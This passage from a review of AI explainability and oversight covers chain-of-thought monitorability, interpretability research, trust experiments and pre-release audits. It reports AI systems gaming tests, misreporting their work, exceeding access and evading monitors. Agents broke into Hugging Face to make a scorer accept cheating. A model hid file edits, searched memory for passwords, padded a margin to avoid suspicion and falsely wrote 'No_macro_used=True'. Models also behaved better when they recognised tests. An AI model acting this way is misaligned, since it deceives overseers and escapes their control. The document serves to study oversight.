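Small differences between the rates mean little, because when Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time, and hints in which someone suggested an answer 53.9% of the time. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that held for other models, the overall rates would understate how well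 their reasoning reveals bad influences.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing something they have recognised. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

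*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that an expert favours C might lead a model to look at C again and find a good argument for it. If the model then writes down that argument, it would be fairer to call its reasoning incomplete than false, because the text describes steps that led to the answer but omits the hint that prompted them.

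This is a reasonable complaint about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help anyone who wants to predict the model's answers. A reader who knows about the argument for C but not the hint will expect the model to choose C next time, but without the hint it may choose A.

### Why incomplete reasoning can still give a warning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that written reasoning is incomplete but still recommends using a *monitor*, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or investigate. A monitor can work without a full account of how the model works, as long as the text contains a sign of trouble when there is trouble.

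They give two reasons to expect such signs. One is that a model may *need* to write its steps down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. Information in a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the text, which the model reads again from the first layer. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to pass through the text at some point. If the most dangerous actions take long planning, some of that planning should appear in the text.

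The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models cheating on a task or obeying malicious instructions on a website have revealed this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

Training may also make a model's written reasoning more revealing than its answer. Developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for the reasoning before it, so the reasoning is under much less pressure to look good. It can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

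None of this guarantees that the relevant part of the reasoning will be in the text, or that people will understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures of *legibility*, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage*, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A model that wrote three clear sentences and did the rest of its reasoning in its activations would have high legibility and low coverage.

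Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitorability is fragile. Developers could destroy it by rewarding reasoning that looks safe, since a model can learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does. They therefore make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users might report problems, but a company worried about embarrassing text may train the model to stop writing it, so disclosure could make the model's behaviour less transparent.

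Their argument is convincing for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. It is weaker for other tasks, and they say it is an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. A model that can do a harmful task entirely in its activations may write nothing suspicious, so they caution against treating the absence of suspicious text as strong evidence of safety.

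### What a model could put into words

Experiments can help determine how much a model can work out without writing it down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside several Claude models for concepts that the models could mention, whether or not they did.

For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the last layer, at that point in the text or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts. If J is the average, h the activations at the layer, and W the matrix that turns last-layer activations into a score for each word, then

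scores ≈ W J h

This leaves out a step that rescales the activations. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would tend to make the model say, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that a few such words can account for.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scores highly in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, random swaps of this kind produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

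So these models can take steps that they don't write down. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 went through 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers and wrote only 49. Korbak and colleagues' argument covers tasks with too many steps for a model to complete without writing some of them down, and the number of steps a model can take without writing may grow as models improve.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To find out what the rest does, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

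| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Still "Yes" |

All four tasks depend on the language, but the swap affected only those in which the model had to report the language or reason about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that removing the most active J-space contents left the model able to write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

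This suggests that written reasoning can be incomplete for two reasons. A model may leave out something it could have mentioned, like the spider, or it may rely on processing it can't report, in which case even an honest account would be incomplete. The addition case might be an example of the second, but the evidence on numbers is unclear. Swaps of number words often failed, which could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the method represents them badly.

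The 10% figure measures variation in the activations, not importance. In one test, the J-space part of a concept's pattern made up only 6–7% of its variation but had a far larger effect on what the model reported than the rest of the pattern did. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues expect it to capture the real structure only approximately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

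### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in its longer safety report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

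The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they concern what Astra can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it stays within its limits more reliably. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

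Those two findings are hard to interpret separately. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and 40% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both misbehaved equally often. Fewer flags are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for Sol, to the extent that the flags depended on the written reasoning. Evidence from the model's actions doesn't have this problem, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

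Astra's design has raised a separate concern. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more steps before the model has to write anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. If other companies take the technique further, models may no longer need to write down the steps that Korbak and colleagues hoped to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

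### Working out motives after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

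According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report, there were about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators inferred from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a post of the same title that the agents were trying to get that program to accept cheating.

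Nobody could have learned this from the break-in alone, because it would have looked much the same if the agents had wanted to steal data. The messages are also better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards. The agents ran in separate environments and used the messages to coordinate, so other agents had to be able to understand and act on them. This resembles Korbak and colleagues' point about hard tasks, because the agents relied partly on the text to carry out the task.

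According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. So a motive that appeared in only a few transcripts would be doubtful, but one that recurs across many agents and fits their actions is much more credible.

Knowing the agents' aim doesn't explain its cause or show whether the next model will share it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects that this could take weeks or months and would require much more than reading transcripts.

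### When written reasoning supports trust

If the steps can be checked, they don't need to be faithful, because a correct proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. Lyu and colleagues had models translate questions into short programs, which a computer then ran, so the answer was certain to follow from the written steps. This gives good grounds for trusting that answer if the program fits the question. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions, such as whether an applicant seems reliable, because no program can settle them.

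When the concern is misconduct, trust should rest on the model and its monitor together. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one run in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases in time. Misconduct then gets through in one run in 100,000. If a new version of the model is harder to read and the monitor catches only 45%, misconduct gets through in about one run in 18,000, even though the model behaves no worse. The developer therefore has to measure the catch rate again for every new model, on tasks like those it will do in use. The estimate will usually come from misconduct that testers provoked, which may be easier to spot than misconduct that arises without prompting.

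If a model writes that it is about to falsify a result, that is a good reason to stop it and check, even if most of its written reasoning is unfaithful. Reasoning that contains nothing alarming justifies some trust when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps, nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good, and the monitor's performance on that model has been measured. Without these conditions, it justifies very little.

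The loan officer's case meets few of these conditions. A model can probably judge one application without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning may omit the factor that decided the outcome. If the text gives the applicant's low income as the reason for refusal, the officer can check that the income figure is correct. To find out whether low income caused the refusal, the officer would do better to run the model again with a higher figure.

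## Experiments on how explanations change people's trust

A loan officer who reads a model's reasons for refusing an applicant might feel more confident in the model, follow its recommendations more often, or get better at noticing when it is wrong. Researchers have studied all three effects and often called each of them trust. Much of this work was prompted by a programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Afroogh and colleagues describe the programme's central aim as user trust, but Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, quote its official aim, which was to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that makes people trust a bad system more would meet the first aim but not the second.

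### Reported trust, reliance and calibrated trust

*Reported trust* is what people say in a questionnaire, for instance by rating their trust from 1 to 7. *Reliance* is what they do with a system's advice. Researchers measure it by how often people's decisions agree with the advice, or how often they change their minds after seeing it. For numerical estimates they use the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

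If an officer values a house at 200,000, sees the model's estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000, the officer has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

To measure calibrated trust, researchers must also know which advice was right. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured at least one of these. They point out that simple counts are hard to interpret because someone who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the experiments, people therefore decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

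Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer working alone is right about 70, of which the model gets 60 right and 10 wrong. When she has the model's advice, her accuracy depends on how she handles the 30 applications on which they disagree.

| How the officer handles disagreements | Agrees with the model | Switches when only the model is right | Keeps her answer when only she is right | Final accuracy |
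|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Never changes her mind | 70% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Switches half the time, at random | 85% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Can usually tell who is right | 88% | 80% | 80% | 84% |

Only the officer who can tell whether she or the model is right does better than the model alone. She agrees with the model at almost the same rate as the officer who switches at random, so a study that measured only reliance would hardly distinguish them.

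Reported trust is a poor substitute for either of the other measures. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its explanations somewhat more, but trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The outcomes are also easy to mix up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures but treats the trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance".

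### A readable model and a flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, which included adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the result. The predictions were almost always identical, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

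In the first experiment, people who saw inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so its behaviour was more transparent to them. They also reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the opaque eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed the predictions no more closely, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them.

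The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Anyone who read the coefficients could work out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, but being able to predict the model's price did not make people question it.

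A second experiment with prices closer to the American average gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could read it were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. People also gave the model's advice about the same weight whether it was readable or opaque. In the last experiment, the researchers added a warning to the screen when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the readable model again did worse without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when it was shown.

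Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment. The last experiment supports this, since a warning about the apartment helped even though the model stayed the same. But the participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, and they received a flat fee, so they had little to gain from checking carefully.

### Whether explanations improve a team's decisions

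In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paid people for accuracy. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help people decide, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help, including explanations, 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

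Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Two tasks involved judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and the third used logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that mattered most. For the logic questions, it was a short argument prepared by a researcher, because no program could produce a reasonable one.

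On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. When they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. In the other tasks, adding explanations also didn't make people significantly more accurate than showing the confidence score without them.

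Two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less because they had seen it make such obvious mistakes.

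People's opinions of the AI's help were also a poor guide to its value. For beer reviews, the best-liked explanations highlighted phrases that a researcher had chosen. Of the people who saw these explanations, 70% said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

### Whether the pattern has held

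Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular explanation or group of users.

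Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and a correlation between explanations and reported trust can't show whether explanations led people to trust the right systems. Ideal explanations would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so their average effect on trust could be zero across equal numbers of each. A larger correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations were better.

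Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of people's performance, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pools data from 4,589 participants to reconcile studies that found benefits with studies that found little effect or even harm. But it compares people who had an AI with explanations to people who had no help, so the AI's recommendations alone might account for any improvement. Isolating the effect of explanations requires comparing the same recommendations with and without them, as Bansal and colleagues did.

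Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments up to 2025 to see what made people's reliance on AI more appropriate. Explanations that showed similar examples or listed the most important features generally had no effect, which agrees with the older results. Deductive explanations, which derive a recommendation from general rules, did help, as did conditions that led people to think harder about the advice. Deductive explanations may have worked better because a person can check whether a rule is correct and fits the case, whereas a highlighted word only shows where the model got its evidence. The review covers too few studies of deductive explanations to be sure.

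Recent results also suggest that people can trust AI too little as well as too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from its help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen. Their judgement of when to rely on it also improved. The paper cites a systematic review that found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, although this varied a lot with the context.

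The older pattern has mostly held for the most common kinds of explanation, which tend to raise reported trust a little without making people better at telling good advice from bad. The exceptions suggest that the kind of explanation and how people use it matter more than whether one is given.

### Showing people a chatbot's predicted personality

These studies mostly used explanations of single decisions. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) instead gave ordinary users information from a language model's activations. At MIT, they asked 80 American adults to design a chatbot that would give people emotional support in difficult times. Each participant wrote a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character, and then talked to the chatbot for ten minutes. Participants could change the prompt at any point.

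Before the conversation, 42 participants saw a circular chart predicting the personality their prompt would produce. The chart covered eight pairs of opposites, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. The other 38 participants saw definitions of the same traits without predictions.

To make the predictions, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, for example to respond with compassion or with detachment. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a pattern b for the trait. The score for a new prompt was

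s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where a is the model's activations at the end of the prompt and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score measures how far the activations point in the trait's direction. The researchers then rescaled it so that the most extreme prompts they had generated for a trait would score 1 or −1.

After the conversation, participants who had seen the chart gave their trust in the chatbot an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = .042). They also liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. On the other measures the groups were much the same:

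| Outcome | With the chart | Without the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Confidence about predicting unintended behaviour | No significant difference | |
| Predicted traits of the final chatbot | No significant difference | |

The evidence that the chart increased people's trust in similar chatbots is weak. Participants who saw the chart trusted those chatbots more afterwards than participants who didn't, but felt no better able to predict what the chatbots would do, which would be worrying if the chart had caused the difference in trust. However, participants had also rated their trust beforehand, and the *change* in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The test statistics show that the group with the chart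 was already slightly more trusting at the start, so part of the later gap probably predated the chart.

Karny and colleagues also compared the groups on many outcomes. Their questionnaire results alone include ten comparisons, and only trust after the conversation had a p-value below .05. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. These tests overlap, so the exact figure would be different, but a single p-value of .042 is weak evidence of an effect on trust.

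Karny and colleagues also asked people to predict their chatbot's traits from the prompt. The predictions correlated positively with the activation scores for all 15 traits that could be analysed, but for 11 of them the predictions were too high or too low on average. For example, people expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. The researchers conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

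This conclusion assumes that the scores are right. The researchers compared people's forecasts with the scores, not with how the chatbots behaved in the saved conversations. If someone forecast an honest chatbot and the score was low, the conversation might have proved the person right. The researchers did check the scores against how strongly another AI model had tried to write a trait into a prompt. The two matched well for empathy and formality but poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the scores reflected the prompt's wording, not the chatbot's behaviour. The scale is also a problem, because participants couldn't know which prompts defined a score of 1.

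People made these forecasts before they saw the chart and didn't repeat them afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart improved their predictions. It shows only that the chart didn't make them feel more confident about unintended behaviour. In a better test, everyone would make a second forecast after seeing the chart, and researchers would compare it with the traits that independent judges found in the conversations.

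### Why explanations can mislead people

One proposed cause of misplaced trust is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychology research in which a person's explanation made listeners more likely to agree, even when the explanation was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes the same problem with longer AI explanations, which people tend to believe if they sound plausible, without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. A loan officer might assume that a model that cites income, debts and payment history has weighed them properly.

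Trusting people more when they can explain their decisions makes some sense, since they often do know more than people who can't. A fluent explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence that its answer is right, because the model can write one just as easily for a wrong answer.

People may also trust a system for reasons largely unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of the calculations, but it hardly changed their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers rather than a company had made it.

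Another proposed cause is the effort of checking advice. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. Someone is more likely to check an AI's draft of an email to their boss than its opinion on the mood of a tweet. On this account, explanations fail when reading and checking them takes as much work as solving the problem, because people then either solve it themselves or accept the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation should help when it makes the AI's mistakes easy to spot.

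The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people accept bad advice because explanations impress them, raising the stakes should make little difference. If they accept it to save effort, they should over-rely on it less when the stakes are higher or the advice is easier to check. The review's evidence on stakes supports the effort account, but both accounts could be true of the same person. Neither explains the apartment experiments very well, in which a simple warning helped people who had apparently overlooked the extra bathrooms.

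### Remedies that researchers have tested

If people don't check because it takes effort, one remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which means making them think before they can accept the advice. A bank might require officers to record their own decision before seeing the model's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, along with asking for a second opinion. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, because people who gave their own estimates first were no longer at a disadvantage with the readable model. But officers would have to do the extra work on every application, including the many that the model gets right.

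Warnings about unusual cases take up less of users' attention because they appear only in those cases, but someone has to know what counts as unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew where to put the warnings because they had designed the strange apartments themselves. They suggest training a second model to detect such cases, though the warnings would then be only as reliable as that model. They also suggest hiding a model's internals until a user asks for them.

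Bansal and colleagues showed people the evidence for an AI's answer, and added the evidence for the next most likely answer only when the AI's confidence was low. This made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

This was difficult because the AI was usually right even when it was less confident. In each set of 50 reviews, it got 7 wrong out of the 25 it was less confident about, and only one wrong out of the other 25. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning, but people who became more sceptical of all 25 of the less confident answers would often reject good advice. To do better, they had to work out which 7 were wrong, and seeing arguments for both answers may not have helped.

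*Adjust for Trust* proposes varying explanations with the user's trust instead of the AI's confidence, and giving supporting explanations only when trust is low. The hypothesis is that sceptical people will read these explanations critically and stop rejecting good advice, without accepting more bad advice. A bank's software would have to estimate how much an officer trusts the AI at each moment. If it based the estimate on how often she agrees with the AI, it could classify her as distrustful when she is correctly rejecting bad advice.

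### Experts who use, debug and audit models

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. These results may not apply to professionals, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee calibrated trust. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked people to judge tutors' responses with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Novices tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, while experts relied on it too little. In most conditions, people with the AI's help, including experts, were less accurate than the AI alone.

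Experts who debug or audit a model have to work out whether it has a flaw and where the flaw is, rather than whether to accept one recommendation. They can choose their own test cases, run the model again and follow up anything suspicious. They succeed if they find the flaw, as most of the teams in the hidden-objective audit did. A tool can help them do this even if it would never help a loan officer with a single application.

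Explanations can also lead people with technical training to trust a model too much. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists who were deciding whether to deploy models. Researchers should test explanation tools on the people who will use them, doing the work they will use them for.

In the apartment experiments, an explanation helped experts but hindered participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue the extra bathrooms. They say that such a case would have been harder to find with an opaque model. Participants who saw the same coefficients while estimating the apartment's price were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

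## How AI companies have used internal analysis before releasing models

AI companies also audit their own models, usually shortly before release. They publish much of what they find in *system cards*, long reports on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. System cards cover real models and real decisions, unlike most experiments with planted flaws or paid volunteers. But no company releases a model both with and without an internal analysis to compare the outcomes. The company that wants to release the model also runs most of the tests and chooses which results to report.

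### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. During training, the model increasingly said that it was being tested. Models rarely misbehave after saying this. Testers could discard those runs, but that wouldn't be enough if the model also recognised tests without saying so.

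The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier version. Several features had become much more active on tests of misbehaviour, including ones they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". On one set of tests, they measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase.

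They also compared the models' outputs. If the new model's scores for each possible next piece of text are n and an older model's are o, the researchers generated text from

n + α(n − o)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model unchanged, and setting α = 1 doubles every difference between the two models. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier, and in one case it called the scenario a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not.

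These comparisons show an association, so the researchers then intervened on 14 patterns of activation that seemed related to tests. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers steered the model away from each pattern and ran the tests again.

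| Test | Said it was a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a pattern suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented workplace scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one workplace scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was logging its actions. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed one of the test-related patterns, it deleted the files.

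Steering away from ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour in the workplace scenarios, so the effect probably doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the features it suppressed might mix recognition of tests with ethical concepts, or that suppressing them might have weakened the model's reasoning. The researchers also checked 1,000 runs of an earlier version without steering. Among runs that didn't mention a test, these features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of it.

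Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. Recognising a test may simply remind it of its principles. After steering, its most common failure was complying with harmful requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, doubts that recognition explains most of the model's improvement, because the model improved in situations that could easily have been real.

### What recognition does to a test result

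If a model behaves better in tests, the tests are misleading even when its reason is harmless. Suppose a model completes 100 test runs without misbehaving. As with the bank's clean tests, this would normally show with 95% confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 3%. But if the model recognised 80 of the tests, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 20 runs are informative, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. If it also recognised some of those 20 without saying so, the bound is higher still.

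How often the model recognises that it is being tested varies a lot between tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its testers about 13% of the time, far less often than in the workplace scenarios. More realistic tests should reduce the problem, though Anthropic cautions that even perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough.

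Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real situations, according to an explanation that Willison quotes. The model had often written that it recognised the scenarios as tests, and the company expected that it had recognised others without mentioning it. Anthropic based the decision mostly on the model's written output and did not need to examine its internals.

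### When models stop mentioning tests

In 2026, a model's written remarks became a less useful guide to whether it recognized a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic reporting an improvement on its measure of how often the model mentions tests, but further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A reader who saw only the first result might have concluded that the tests had become more trustworthy.

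The difference was sharper for Opus 4.7. According to a summary by allthings.how, the model mentioned an evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, but suppressing its internal signs of recognising one increased deception more than it had in earlier models. The internal experiment revealed a weakness in the tests that was not apparent from the model's remarks.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to measure directly how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. It built a tool like AuditBench's activation oracles from an earlier version of the model, and used it to describe the model's activations. The descriptions mentioned a test in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioural tests, excluding cases where the scenario itself mentioned one. As a check, Anthropic applied the tool to 465 transcripts of staff using the model for programming.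 Only seven of roughly 2,700 replies showed signs of recognition, so the tool wasn't reporting tests regardless of context.

The 29% figure is rough because the tool can invent details and a separate probe for recognition agreed with it only weakly. The tests also involve much higher stakes than ordinary programming, so realism is not the only difference between them.

Suppressing an early Mythos Preview model's recognition of tests mainly made it more willing to help people misuse it. This had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power, and overall the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, did not always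 mention that it had recognised a test.

### What a 24-hour review missed

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview's abilities to delay its use inside the company. For 24 hours, only a small group could test the model while staff ran about a dozen checks, including an audit in which they suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The reviewers found no coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic made the model available to its staff on 24 February.

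Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, when it monitored that use. For example, early versions searched a computer's memory for passwords, and one hid its file changes from the record of edits. Anthropic says that its review hadn't tested enough long working sessions, that the worst behaviour was rare, and that the one-day limit encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures.

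The internal analysis was more useful for interpreting these incidents. In one, staff had told the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It used the answer, and to avoid suspicion it gave a wider margin of error than it needed. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the search was an honest mistake. Features related to cheating became active after the answer appeared.

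The model had also written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which was enough to suspect a cover-up without examining its activations. The internal evidence added more in another case, where the model had instructions not to use macros (small scripts that automate a task). It used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about how anyone would grade the work, but the tool that describes activations produced phrases about tricking a checker. A careful reader could have seen that the line was false, but not necessarily why the model had added it. Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent reasoning affected what the model wrote.

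### A readable label can suggest the wrong prediction

When Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords, a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature made the model more likely to call the task unsafe and refuse, although someone who knew only that the feature was active might expect this to increase the searching. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods instead.

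Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the dangerous action and the fact that it is bad. Strengthening it a little can make the action more likely in some settings, while strengthening it a lot leads to refusal. The researchers were also surprised that steering the model towards patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission.

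These results are better grounds for prediction than the labels alone, because the researchers changed the features and recorded what happened. But the researchers also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. Most of this analysis used early versions of the model, so its explanations may not hold for the version the company releases.

### Effects on release decisions

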